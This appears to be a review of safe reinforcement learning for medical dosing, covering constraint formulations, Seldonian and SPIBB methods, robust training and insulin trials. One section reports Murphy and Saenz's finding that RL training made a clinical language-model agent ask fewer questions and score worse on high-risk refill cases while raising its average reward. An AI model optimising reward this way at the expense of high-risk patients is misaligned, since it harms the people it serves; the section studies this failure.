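A penalty discourages hazardous choices but does not forbid them. The retrained policy can still make one, and lose 30 points, if it predicts a larger gain later. It still made hazardous choices at 1.9% of decision points. Festor and colleagues showed that this was an improvement on recorded practice, but they had not said in advance what rate would be acceptable, so they did not show that the policy met a limit.

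The choice of denominator also matters. Scenario A decisions made up 1.6% of all the clinicians' decisions, but 54% of those made when MAP was below 55. If low blood pressure became half as common, the 1.6% figure would halve even if clinicians responded to it as before. The 54% figure is therefore a better measure of clinicians' behaviour, and the 1.6% figure is a better measure of how often patients face the hazard.

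A list of hazards can also be incomplete. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) warns that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and that a policy that considers only the patient's current state may recommend such changes. None of the four scenarios would detect this. Festor and colleagues themselves say that a finished system should cover the hazard of rapid fluid infusions in patients with heart failure.

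### Six forms of limit

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes cumulative limits, which apply to a total over time, from instantaneous ones, which apply at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives formulas for seven variants. The first four rows below adapt these to insulin. The last two add comparisons that matter when patients differ or change.

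In the formulas, s is the patient's state at decision t and a is the dose. The harm indicator c equals 1 if a harmful low occurs at that step and 0 otherwise. E means the average over patients, P means probability, and H is the rate of harm under a policy. All the numbers except the two doses in the first row are illustrative.

| Form | Formula | Insulin example |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on an action | aₜ ≤ A(sₜ) at every t | At most 0.5 units/kg a day, or 0.25 with poor kidney function |
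| Bound on a patient state | sₜ outside the unsafe set at every t | Glucose never below 54 mg/dL |
| Bound on average harm | E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d | On average, at most 0.05 lows per stay |
| Bound on the probability of harm | P(Σ cₜ ≥ 1) ≤ δ | At most 5% of stays include a low |
| Margin against usual care | H(policy) − H(usual care) ≤ m | At most 0.5 percentage points more days with a low than under the ward's dosing table |
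| Bound in every subgroup | H(policy, g) ≤ d(g) for every group g | Lows on at most 1.5% of days without kidney impairment and 4.5% of days with it |

**Cap on an action.** *Managing Diabetes in Patients Hospitalized in Internal Medicine Units* describes a randomised trial that compared the two doses in hospital patients with poor kidney function. The lower dose caused less hypoglycaemia without worsening glucose control. Using it as the cap limits an 80-kilogram patient to 20 units instead of 40. A cap is the easiest limit to test, because developers can feed the software any number of invented patients and check the doses. It still holds when the population shifts, but the harm from a permitted dose may change, since 20 units may suit a patient who eats dinner but endanger one who is fasting before surgery. A cap does not prevent underdosing, and it allows sudden jumps in dose unless a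 second cap limits the change from the previous dose.

**A bound on a patient state** is closer to the harm, but no dosing rule can guarantee that a sick person's glucose will never fall below 54. A minimum share of time in safe states is a more realistic limit. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured that share for policies treating low blood pressure in *MedGym*, a set of simulated patients built from clinical data, but did not require a minimum. Their target was a MAP of 65 to 80, but their safety score counted all time at 65 or above as safe, so one set of policies averaged 81 with no penalty for time above 80. The safe share of time also varied widely between patients. Under one policy trained on the whole population, it averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across ten test patients.

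Constrained Markov decision processes typically set a **bound on average harm** and maximise reward within it. A bound of 0.05 lows per stay allows five lows in 100 stays, and they could all happen to one patient. The standard formula also gives later harms less weight. If that weight were multiplied by 0.9 at each step, as RL-DITR did for rewards, then with seven steps a day a low two days from now would count 23% as much as one today. There is no obvious clinical reason for this, so it is better to count every low equally.

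**Bound on the probability of harm.** This form limits the probability that a stay includes at least one low, so a patient with five lows counts only once. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of at least one harm can never exceed the expected number of harms. If a policy averages at most 0.05 lows per stay, then at most 5% of stays include one, but the reverse does not follow. A hospital could also break this limit simply because its patients started staying longer. If each day independently carries a 1% risk, 5.9% of six-day stays will include a low, compared with 11.4% of twelve-day stays.

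**Margin against usual care.** A limit on how much more harm the policy may cause than usual care is useful when nobody can agree on an absolute figure. It also allows for shifts in the population, since an influx of sicker patients will often raise the rate of harm under both the policy and usual care. But it permits whatever harm usual care already causes, plus the margin. It also requires recent data on patients receiving usual care, which a hospital stops collecting once it uses the policy for everyone.

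**A bound in every subgroup** prevents good results in one group from cancelling out bad results in another, as they did in the COAG warfarin trial. It cannot protect groups that the record does not identify, such as carriers of the untested warfarin variants. Small groups also produce so few events that their true event rates remain uncertain.

### A 2% limit on severe low glucose

Suppose a hospital decides that severe hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) may occur on at most 2% of patient-days. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) defines severe hypoglycaemia precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition. For 2026, its *Hospital Harm* measure counts an adult's stay if a test shows glucose below 40 mg/dL within 24 hours after the patient receives a glucose-lowering drug. The reading doesn't count if a repeat test within five minutes is above 80 mg/dL, because bedside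 tests sometimes give falsely low results. Each stay counts only once, however many low readings the patient has.

Patient-days are a better unit for a policy that sets doses daily. In *Development and validation of a prediction model for insulin-associated hypoglycemia*, Mathioudakis, Everett and colleagues (2018) counted the days on which a patient at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore received at least one unit of injected insulin. Of 128,657 such patient-days, 1.2% were followed within 24 hours by a glucose reading below 54 mg/dL, and 4.2% by one of 70 or below. If the hospital setting the limit takes "severe" to mean below 54, a 2% limit is somewhat above the Johns Hopkins rate under ordinary care.

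The limit could then read: "A low is a blood test showing glucose below 54 mg/dL, unless a repeat within five minutes shows more than 80. No more than 2% of the days on which the policy sets an adult inpatient's insulin dose may be followed by a low within 24 hours." It should also specify how often staff test, since a ward that replaces four finger-pricks a day with a continuous sensor will find more lows in the same patients. The limit also needs a counting period and a required level of confidence, because a ward with a true rate of 2.5% would record lows after eight or fewer of 400 patient-days about a third of the time, and appear to meet the limit.

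Now suppose the rate is 1% in most patients and 4% in those with kidney impairment. These figures are invented, but the direction is realistic. *Insulin use in chronic kidney disease and the risk of hypoglycemic events* reports that serious hypoglycaemia was about 5.3 times as likely in insulin users with severely reduced kidney function as in people with preserved function who did not use insulin. (That ratio combines the effects of insulin and kidney disease.) If q is the share of patient-days that involve kidney impairment, the overall rate is:

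(1 − q) × 1% + q × 4% = 1% + q × 3%

With an 80/20 mix, the rate is 0.8% + 0.8% = 1.6%, which is within the limit. With a 50/50 mix, it is 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%, which exceeds the limit even though the policy and the rate in each subgroup are the same. The formula shows that the rate exceeds the limit when q is greater than one-third.

Patients with kidney impairment had a 4% risk all along, twice the overall limit, but the 1.6% average hid it. An average can also hide an increase in risk. If only 10% of patient-days involved kidney impairment and the rate in that group rose from 4% to 10%, the overall rate would be 1.9%, still within the hospital's limit.

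The move to a 50/50 mix stays within the subgroup limits in the table, 1.5% and 4.5%, but the rise to 10% does not. Someone has to justify accepting more harm in patients with kidney impairment, though. A uniform limit of 2% would have ruled the policy out for them from the start, unless its developers could make their doses safer. A hospital could also calculate the overall rate as if the mix were always 80/20. That rate would stay at 1.6% after the move to 50/50, showing that the patients had changed but the policy's performance within each group had not. The hospital would still need the unadjusted rate to know how many patients were being harmed. The CMS measure has no such adjustment and no subgroup limits, and it collects patients' payer, race, ethnicity and sex alongside the count, but not their kidney function.

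Subgroup limits depend on the record identifying the right patients. In the Johns Hopkins data, chronic kidney disease of stage 3 or worse appears in 30% of the earlier admissions but 9% of the later ones. Recorded type 2 diabetes also fell, from 60% to 46%, while the rate of readings below 54 hardly changed. This suggests that much of the difference came from how diagnoses were recorded. In the invented example, if 30% of patient-days involved kidney impairment but the record showed only 9%, the group that appeared to have healthy kidneys would have a rate of 1.7% instead of 1%. That would break its 1.5% limit even though neither the patients nor the policy had changed.

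AMLAS also requires a description of the setting in which the safety claim applies. For this policy, the description should state that the 2% limit holds only while kidney impairment accounts for no more than a third of patient-days and the two subgroup rates stay the same. Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case written once, before use, cannot account for later changes in care, including those the software itself causes. The hospital can at least use its admission records to check the share of patient-days with kidney impairment before the extra lows occur.

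## Training a policy to respect the limit

Once a hospital has set a limit, such as low glucose on at most 2% of patient-days, developers have to find a policy that meets it. Most methods build the limit into training, rather than training for reward alone and checking the harm afterwards. The methods differ in what they guarantee, and each guarantee depends on an assumption about future patients.

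### A price on harm

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, set up medical treatment as a constrained Markov decision process, with a bound on average harm. With one kind of harm, the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, R(π) is its expected total reward, C(π) is its expected total harm and d is the limit. R(π) and C(π) are averages over the mix of patients starting treatment and the ways each might respond, so C(π) can change even if π stays the same.

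Developers often solve this problem through its Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into a price:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

For any fixed penalty weight λ, training looks for the policy with the highest reward minus λ times harm. Training then raises λ if that policy's harm is above the limit and lowers it if the harm is below.

Suppose a policy must choose one of three doses for a group of similar patients, and the limit on harm is 2%. Each score below is the benefit minus the penalty weight times the harm in percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

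| Dose | Benefit | Harm | Score at price 0.5 | Score at price 1 | Score at price 4 | Harm in new patients | Their score at price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2% | 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 2% | 7 | 6 | 0 | 4% | 4 |
| High | 10 | 5% | 7.5 | 5 | −10 | 10% | 0 |

The middle dose is the best one within the limit. It beats the high dose when 8 − 2λ > 10 − 5λ, or λ > 2/3, and the low dose when 8 − 2λ > 5 − λ, or λ < 3. The policy therefore chooses the middle dose for any penalty λ between 2/3 and 3. Training can find such a value automatically. When λ is 0, the policy chooses the high dose, whose harm is 3 points over the limit. If λ rises by 0.25 for each point of excess, it becomes 0.75, and the policy switches to the middle dose. Harm is then exactly at the limit, so λ stops changing.

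Suppose harm doubles at every dose because the patients have changed. At a penalty weight of 1, the middle dose still has the highest score, but its harm is now 4%, twice the limit. A locked policy would keep giving the middle dose regardless of the original weight, because the weight matters only during training. Retraining on the new patients' records with the old weight would not help either. The developer has to solve the constrained problem again, which pushes the weight above 1.5 and selects the low dose, with 2% harm and a benefit of 5. The next version should therefore keep the limit and recalculate the weight. The 30-point penalty that Festor and colleagues gave the AI Clinician was a fixed weight of this kind.

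The best policy that respects the limit sometimes assigns treatments at random. If the limit in the example were 3%, the highest average benefit would come from giving a random third of patients the high dose and the rest the middle dose. Harm would average 3% and benefit about 8.7. Few clinicians would accept treating identical patients differently for this reason, so developers may prefer to consider only policies without randomization, even though this loses a little benefit.

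If the harm estimates are right, the solution keeps average harm within the limit in patients like those in the training data. But the estimates always contain some error, and training tends to pick policies whose harm it has underestimated, because it searches many policies for one whose estimated harm is just low enough. Patients unlike those in the training data add a further risk. A benchmark of eight constrained algorithms, described with methods for blocking unsafe actions, measures this risk directly.

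### Methods that can refuse to return a policy

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), deal with estimation error by requiring evidence before a policy can replace the current one. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user defines a measure g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, and chooses a tolerable failure probability δ. The algorithm a, given data D, must then satisfy:

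P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm typically splits the data in two. It uses one part to pick a candidate policy and the other to test whether the candidate meets the limit. If the candidate passes, the algorithm returns it. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the current policy stays in place.

For the hospital's 2% limit, suppose δ is 5% and the test uses 600 patient-days that were not used to choose the candidate. For simplicity, assume that patients received the candidate's doses on those days and that the days are independent. If the true rate were 2%, six or fewer lows would occur less than 5% of the time, and seven or fewer about 9% of the time. The candidate therefore passes with six or fewer lows and fails with seven or more. The test is demanding enough that a candidate with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, would still fail about 39% of the time.

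Lows are easy to test because each day either has one or does not. For harm scores that vary in size, a strict Seldonian algorithm can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score with a fixed range but needs far more data. With an observed rate of 1%, Hoeffding's inequality would need about 15,000 patient-days to show that the hospital's true rate of lows was below 2%. Thomas and colleagues therefore used Student's t-test in their insulin experiment. The t-test needs less data but is only approximately valid, and they call algorithms that rely on it quasi-Seldonian.

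The experiment concerned the insulin that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. The dose came from a standard formula:

dose = (glucose − 108) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. With a CF of 12 and a CR of 10, someone with a glucose of 180 mg/dL who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate would inject 12 units of insulin, 6 to cover the carbohydrate and 6 to correct the glucose. A lower CR gives more insulin. The patient was one adult in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. A hypothetical physician allowed CR to range from 8.5 to 11 and CF from 10 to 15, which included settings that caused frequent low blood glucose.

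Each simulated day used random settings from these ranges. The algorithm considered 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original area. To judge each one, it could essentially use only the days whose settings fell inside it, about 45 of the 180. Because there were only 27 candidates, the algorithm tested them all on the same data without holding any back, and used a stricter threshold to allow for the repeated testing. The constraint was that low glucose, weighted by severity, must not become more common than under the original ranges. The δ of 5% was the permitted chance of returning a policy that broke this constraint, not a permitted rate of low glucose.

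Thomas and colleagues ran the experiment 200 times with different random meals and settings. Their Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after a month of data and always did so after about 180 days. It never returned a policy that made low glucose more common. A comparison algorithm without the safety test often returned such policies when it had little data, even though its reward already penalised low glucose. Its failure rate had fallen to roughly 5% by about 75 days, around the time the Seldonian algorithm began to return policies frequently, so in this case the test added little delay.

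The constraint covered only low blood sugar, and the policies that reduced it also increased the time the simulated patient spent above 180 mg/dL. When Thomas and colleagues changed the constraint to forbid that increase, each of the 27 options either violated it or reduced the reward, and the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every run. UMass' *AI Safety*, the research group's plain-language account, explains that this result can mean either that the user has asked for something impossible or that there is too little data.

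The guarantee assumes that future patients come from the same distribution as the data. Thomas and colleagues describe finding bounds that hold under even a slight shift in case mix as an open problem. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. Each run may fail with probability δ, so the chance of at least one failure in k runs can be as high as kδ. If a hospital retrains a policy every month with δ at 5%, this upper bound reaches 60% within a year. Updating safely under continuing change needs other methods, which are discussed with the response to a breach.

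### Staying close to usual care

Another way to limit the damage from estimation error is to depart from clinicians' practice only where there are enough records to judge the change. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Romain Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, counts how often each treatment appears in the records for each state. If a treatment appears often enough in a state, the new policy may use it there more or less often than clinicians did. Otherwise, the policy must match their rate exactly.

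Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, built on a softer version that gives the policy a budget for departing from usual practice. For each state x, the new policy π and the clinicians' policy π_b must satisfy:

Σ e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε

The sum runs over the possible treatments a, e is the uncertainty about each treatment's effects, and ε is the budget. In an invented example, clinicians give 20 units of insulin to 90% of patients in a given state and 30 units to the other 10%. The uncertainty is 0.1 for the common dose and 0.4 for the rare one. Moving a share p of all these patients from 20 to 30 units uses 0.5p of the budget, so with ε at 0.1 the policy can move up to 20% of them, bringing the total on the higher dose to 30%. With enough records to cut both uncertainties to a fifth of these values, the policy could give everyone 30 units.

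Satija and colleagues extended SPIBB to protect several outcomes at once. Ordinary SPIBB could allow a policy that improved glucose control but caused more episodes of low glucose, as long as the combined score improved. Their version also requires that no single outcome be worse than under the clinicians' policy, according to the model estimated from the records. Users still choose how to weight the outcomes, but a badly chosen weight cannot make the policy sacrifice one outcome for another. This requirement resembles the margin against usual care, applied to each outcome separately.

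With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's value on each outcome is below the clinicians' by at most ε × v_max / (1 − γ), where v_max is the largest possible value and γ is the factor that discounts each later step. With γ at 0.9, as in RL-DITR, and ε at 0.1, the permitted shortfall equals v_max, so the guarantee is practically useless. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the permitted shortfall to a tenth of v_max, but it may leave little room for improvement. In the insulin example, the policy could then raise the share of patients on 30 units only from 10% to 12%, or to 20% with the better records.

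Satija and colleagues applied the method to records of fluids and vasopressors given to patients with sepsis. They assume that the recorded state is complete, and they exclude changing environments. The comparison with clinicians therefore holds only for patients like those in the records. SPIBB will also preserve a harmful habit if clinicians followed it so consistently that the records contain few alternatives.

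Conservative bandits apply similar caution while learning from live patients, one decision at a time. They try new options only while the running total of successes stays, with high probability, at or above a set fraction of what usual care would have achieved. Suppose usual care succeeds in 80% of patients and the hospital will accept 90% of that, or 72%. Before a new dose has been tried, the algorithm has to allow for the possibility that it always fails. Nine patients on usual care produce 7.2 expected successes, which is 72% of ten, so the tenth patient can receive the new dose. If the results raise the lowest plausible success rate for the new dose, the algorithm can use it more often.

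The guarantee applies to the total, not to each patient. After 100 patients on usual care, the algorithm has enough credit to give 11 patients in a row a dose that fails every time. The standard version also assumes that success rates are constant. If sicker patients arrive, the algorithm can use credit from healthier patients to experiment on the sicker ones.

Yan and colleagues' guarded offline RL tries to keep the policy to patient states and treatments that are well represented in the records, without requiring it to stay close to the clinicians' choices. They argue that avoiding rare treatments is not enough, because a series of common treatments can still lead to a rare state. For example, a policy could give a patient an ordinary amount of fluid every four hours until the total was higher than almost any in the records.

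The method first learns a model of patients from the records. It then draws a tight boundary around the recorded combinations of patient state and treatment, and trains the policy on the model with a limit on how often the policy may cross that boundary. The method aims to keep the policy inside the boundary for a set number of steps, with a probability the developers choose. A separate limit on harm is based on medical knowledge, because treatments found in the records can also be unsafe.

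The published formula behind this guarantee may contain an error. For a 5% chance of a badly drawn boundary, and a gap of 0.01 between two settings that control how tight it is, the formula requires only 13 recorded combinations, which is implausibly few for patients described by many measurements. A bound in the usual Hoeffding form would require about 15,000. Yan and colleagues also proved the result for one kind of boundary but used simpler approximations in their experiments.

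On American intensive care records of sepsis, the policy's estimated reduction in mortality was 78% compared with clinicians. No sepsis treatment has come close to that in a trial, so the figure probably reflects the estimation method more than the policy. The guard also works only during training. If a hospital later admits patients unlike any in the records, the policy will still recommend treatment for them. Patients who resemble those in the records but respond differently, for example because a ward has doubled a steroid dose that isn't recorded, will still fall inside the boundary.

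### Training for a range of populations

The methods so far assume that future patients will resemble past ones. Robust training relaxes this assumption. Developers specify a set of plausible populations and look for the policy with the best worst-case result across them. In the three-dose example, they might require the policy to meet the 2% limit even if harm doubles. Only the low dose qualifies, so current patients get a benefit of 5 instead of 8 in order to protect future ones. If harm triples, the low dose causes 3% harm and the guarantee no longer applies.

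The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on which models of patients the set includes. Satija and colleagues describe the classic construction, which includes every model that is statistically compatible with the records. This set shrinks as records accumulate, because it represents uncertainty about past patients. A set built from a hospital's million pre-pandemic records would have been very small and would not have included widespread steroid use. To cover a future shift, someone has to decide how far kidney function, measurement or insulin resistance might plausibly change, and more data from the old population cannot settle that.

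Robust training also has practical drawbacks. Satija and colleagues cite experiments in which policies trained for the worst case were too cautious. They also cite a proof that finding the policy whose worst-case improvement over usual care is largest is computationally intractable in general. SPIBB avoids both problems by optimising for the most likely model and restricting the policy.

### Safety between decisions

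These methods usually treat care as a series of separate steps, but a patient can deteriorate between them. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, trained policies that choose both the treatment and the time of the next assessment, with at most eight decision points. The safety limit applies throughout, including between assessments.

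A safety margin enforces the limit. At each decision, the patient must be far enough from the unsafe region that the worst likely deterioration before the next assessment would not take them into it. Suppose lactate must stay below 8.5 mmol/L and could rise by 0.5 mmol/L an hour. A patient at 7 can wait up to three hours, but a patient at 8 can wait only one. To keep the total risk of a breach below 5% over eight intervals, the proof requires that the margin fail with a probability of only about 0.3% per interval.

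Wang and colleagues tested the policies in a simulator built from one patient with sepsis. When trained with a constrained method, the policy that chose its own assessment times kept lactate within the limit in 100% of 500 runs, compared with 0.6% for the policy with equally spaced assessments. Flexible timing alone was not enough, since two methods without a constraint kept lactate within the limit in only 26% and 3% of runs.

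The difference was large, but the experiment did not test the full theory. The researchers measured safety only after the first 20 hours and used a fixed margin instead of one that grew with the waiting time. Their limit of 8.5 was also lenient, as they acknowledge, because lactate above 4 is already associated with much higher mortality. The guarantee holds only if future patients deteriorate no faster than the margin allows. If an infection progressed faster, the policy could schedule the next assessment too late.

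### When more training makes rare cases worse

Some newer policies are language-model agents, which gather information through conversation and then act. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied how RL affects such agents when the reward has no separate limit on harm. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent decides whether to approve, change, refuse or escalate a request to refill a prescription for a blood-pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller. It can first ask about up to 12 findings, such as declining kidney function. The reward is a score for the final decision minus 0.03 for each question.

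The agent was MedGemma, a small medical language model. Murphy and Saenz first trained it on example conversations. They then used RL, in which the model tried each case eight times and training reinforced the better attempts. They tested each version on 60 new cases, seven of them high-risk.

| Version of the agent | Average reward, all cases | Average reward, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
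|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the task | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After example conversations | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After further RL | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

RL raised the average score by 0.113 overall but lowered it by 0.163 on high-risk cases. The other 53 cases must therefore have gained about 0.15 on average. Asking fewer questions directly added 0.045 per case, and the rest of the gain came from better-scoring decisions. On these figures, RL would lower the overall average in any clinic where more than about 48% of requests were high-risk.

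One of the study's measures did not show the decline. Murphy and Saenz sampled 12 attempts per case and counted the cases in which at least one attempt was close to ideal. All seven high-risk cases met this standard both before and after RL, because an agent that usually acts too soon can still get one attempt in 12 right.

The researchers also tried rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. This helped in a separate diagnostic task, but in the refill task the high-risk average still fell to 0.043. The reward penalized questions but set no minimum for high-risk patients, so training could improve the total while outcomes for those patients got worse. This illustrates the case for a separate limit, although the evidence is limited to seven simulated high-risk cases and one training run per method, with scores that the researchers assigned themselves. The study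 did not test whether adding such a minimum would have prevented the decline.

They also found a failure that a constraint could not have helped with. In the diagnostic task, they removed all high-risk cases from the example conversations, and the resulting agent never chose emergency treatment. RL can reinforce only what an agent sometimes does, so it could not teach this agent to choose emergency treatment. When they kept 30% of the high-risk examples, the agent chose emergency treatment in 21% of its attempts, but RL still did not reliably correct the problem.

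## Choosing and testing a dosing policy: insulin, warfarin and other drugs

Dosing suits machine learning better than most treatment decisions do, because results come back quickly and often. A hospital patient on insulin may have seven glucose readings a day, and patients in large warfarin trials had an INR test roughly every two weeks. Doctors also agree on a target range for each drug, so a learning method can score almost every dose. In sepsis, the most important outcome is survival, which is known only once, after dozens of decisions, so it is hard to tell which of them helped.

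Time in range is still a proxy for the injuries patients care about avoiding. A trial large enough to measure time in range is usually far too small to detect a difference in injuries, as in COAG, so most evidence on learned dosing policies is about readings rather than injuries.

### Two insulin systems from one department

Wang and colleagues trained RL-DITR, the insulin policy from Shanghai, using a patient model that predicts how glucose will respond to each dose. They combined three scores in training. The first rewards the policy for favouring recorded doses that led to good glucose levels, the second rewards it for choosing doses that the patient model predicts will lead to good levels, and the third penalises it for differing from the clinician's dose.

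To plan a day's doses, the software works through seven time slots. For each slot, the policy proposes a dose and the patient model predicts the result. The software keeps the ten most promising sequences at each step and recommends the best. This search, like the search for a policy during training, tends to favour overly optimistic predictions. The patient model's average error is about 38 mg/dL, so a patient with a predicted glucose of 100 could easily end up at 62. Penalising departures from the clinicians' doses reduces this risk.

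Wang and colleagues first compared RL-DITR's doses with reference doses that a panel of three specialists chose for 40 patients. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. The policy therefore doses much like a fairly experienced endocrinologist, but agreement with experts cannot show that patients would do better.

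The researchers then used RL-DITR to treat 16 inpatients for five days, with doctors free to reject its advice. Time in range rose from 61.4% in the first 24 hours to 85.5% in the last 24, while time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed. The study had no control group, and these patients would probably have improved under any competent doctor, because they had been admitted to get their glucose under control and were eating standard meals.

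The randomised trial by Ying and colleagues tested a different system, iNCDSS. The two are easy to confuse because the same department built both, several researchers worked on both, and both recommend doses inside the hospital's record system. For the iNCDSS algorithm, the trial report cites *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes a model trained on 38,406 insulin doses given to 3,275 patients. The model uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict the dose a doctor prescribed. It is not trained with a reward and does not look for better treatment than the records contain.

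The dates are also consistent with iNCDSS and RL-DITR being separate systems. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study to Assess the Efficacy and Safety of iNCDSS*, the hospital set up iNCDSS in 2019. It installed RL-DITR in November 2021, a month after the randomised trial began screening patients. The trial is therefore evidence for a policy that imitates endocrinologists, and does not show that reinforcement learning chooses good doses.

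### What the iNCDSS trial found

Ying and colleagues randomly assigned 75 patients to iNCDSS and 74 to dosing by three senior endocrinologists, each with more than ten years' experience. Every patient wore a glucose sensor for the five days, but neither the patients nor the doctors used its readings. The table gives the share of time at each glucose level. The differences are adjusted for hospital and for glucose control at the start, so they do not always equal the gap between the two columns.

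| Glucose (mg/dL) | iNCDSS | Senior physicians | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–180 | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Above 250 | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| 54–70 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Below 54 | 0.0% (median) | 0.0% (median) | −0.2 (−0.9 to 0.4) |

The investigators decided in advance to call iNCDSS noninferior if the confidence interval ruled out a loss of 6 percentage points of time in range, or about 86 minutes a day. The interval ended at a loss of 2.7 points, so iNCDSS met this criterion comfortably, but the result did not show that it was better.

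The result also shows that an uncontrolled trial can make software look more effective than it is. In an earlier pilot of iNCDSS with 23 patients, Chen and colleagues saw typical daily glucose fall from 203 to 142 mg/dL within a week, but the randomised comparison suggests that good doctors would have achieved most of that drop without the software.

Ying and colleagues applied the 6-point margin to time in range but set no margin for low glucose. The interval for time between 54 and 70 includes an increase of up to 1.8 points, or 26 minutes a day. No patient in either group had a reading below 40, but only 75 patients used the system, so this result is compatible with a true risk of up to about 4% per patient. A hospital with a safety limit on severe lows would need a much larger trial to show that the system met it.

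### Patients the trial left out

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that all three hospitals were in China and that the trial did not cover patients on steroids, on nutritional support, or with high glucose caused by acute illness. They still suggest that the system could suit general wards, because many participants had other chronic diseases. This argument is weak because a person with stable heart disease needs roughly the same insulin from one day to the next, whereas someone with pneumonia who has just started a steroid may not. A model that has learned how endocrinologists adjust doses for stable patients will probably raise the dose too slowly when a patient starts a steroid and cut it too slowly when the patient stops.

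The doctors checking the doses would also change. Physicians on the endocrinology wards reviewed every recommendation and would probably have recognised a bad one. On a surgical ward, where patients would most need this check, the reviewer may be a junior doctor who relies on the software because no specialist is available, and who would be less likely to notice a bad dose.

The type of insulin may also matter. Among patients on premixed insulin, a fixed blend of fast- and slow-acting types, time in range was almost the same in both groups (74.7% and 74.5%). Among those taking separate background and mealtime insulin, it was 81.1% with iNCDSS and 73.3% with physicians. The subgroups were too small for firm conclusions, but the average result might not hold in a hospital that uses a different mix of regimens.

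Intensive care is even less like the trial's setting, because staff there often give insulin intravenously and adjust it within hours. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) trained policies for this task on past records and estimated that they performed about as well as clinicians, but did not use them to treat patients. In simulations of four treatment tasks, Luo found that common RL algorithms performed inconsistently when patients responded differently to drugs or when measurements were noisy or missing.

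### Weekly advice at home

Insulin policies used at home operate with less supervision but more data. University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes an algorithm that Anas El Fathi developed for people who inject long-acting insulin once a day. Each week, it recommends a new dose based on the previous two weeks of continuous glucose monitor readings. In a 16-week randomised trial of 30 people, average time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm, and from 50.2% to 55.3% in the control group.

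That is a gain of 21 points against 5, far more than iNCDSS achieved over senior physicians, but the control groups were very different. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Effect and Safety of a Novel CGM-Based Titration Algorithm* shows that the trial assigned two people to the algorithm for every control, which would leave only about ten controls. The controls' doses followed a standard rule based on finger-prick tests, and they could not see their sensor readings. People who can see their glucose all day may eat differently or notice problems sooner, so the monitor could account for part of the gain.

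Koehn (2026), in *CGM beats finger-prick testing in T2DM insulin trial*, reports on a trial that measured the monitor's effect in 303 people, who adjusted their own insulin for 16 weeks using either a monitor or finger-pricks. Average HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over the past few months, started at 8.8% in both groups and ended at 8.0% with the monitor and 8.7% without. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* isolates the algorithm's effect better, because all 84 participants had sensors. All had type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. Over 12 weeks, the algorithm's weekly dose advice lowered HbA1c by 0.40 points more than a calculator that did not adapt. The two trials suggest that monitors and dosing algorithms each help, and that the Virginia trial measured their combined effect.

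The Virginia trial's design also removed some of the danger. People who took sulfonylureas or glinides, pills that can cause low glucose by themselves, had to be willing to halve the dose, and the trial allowed at most nine of them to complete it. It excluded anyone who used fast-acting insulin or was planning an operation that would require less insulin. In ordinary practice, a patient may keep taking the full dose of a sulfonylurea while the algorithm raises the insulin. Novo Nordisk, which makes the insulin used in the trial, funded the trial, and the investigators say that larger and longer trials are needed.

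### Automated insulin pumps

Automated insulin delivery adjusts doses without a weekly wait. A sensor reports glucose every few minutes, and a pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of background insulin in response. Most systems still require the user to enter meals. Many thousands of people now rely on these systems, which are the most widely used example of software that sets a drug dose without a doctor approving each change.

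The pump usually adapts only a few numbers that describe its user. Omnipod 5, for instance, estimates a person's daily insulin needs and updates the estimate from recent insulin use whenever the person replaces the disposable pump, about every three days. The rule that turns this estimate and the glucose readings into a dose stays the same until the manufacturer releases new software. The policy is therefore locked, even though two users with the same glucose readings may get different doses.

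Some limits stay fixed no matter how much the estimate changes. Users of Omnipod 5 can choose a glucose target only between 110 and 150 mg/dL. The software also caps automatic delivery and stops it when glucose is low. Some research systems add a shield that predicts low glucose to help block unsafe actions.

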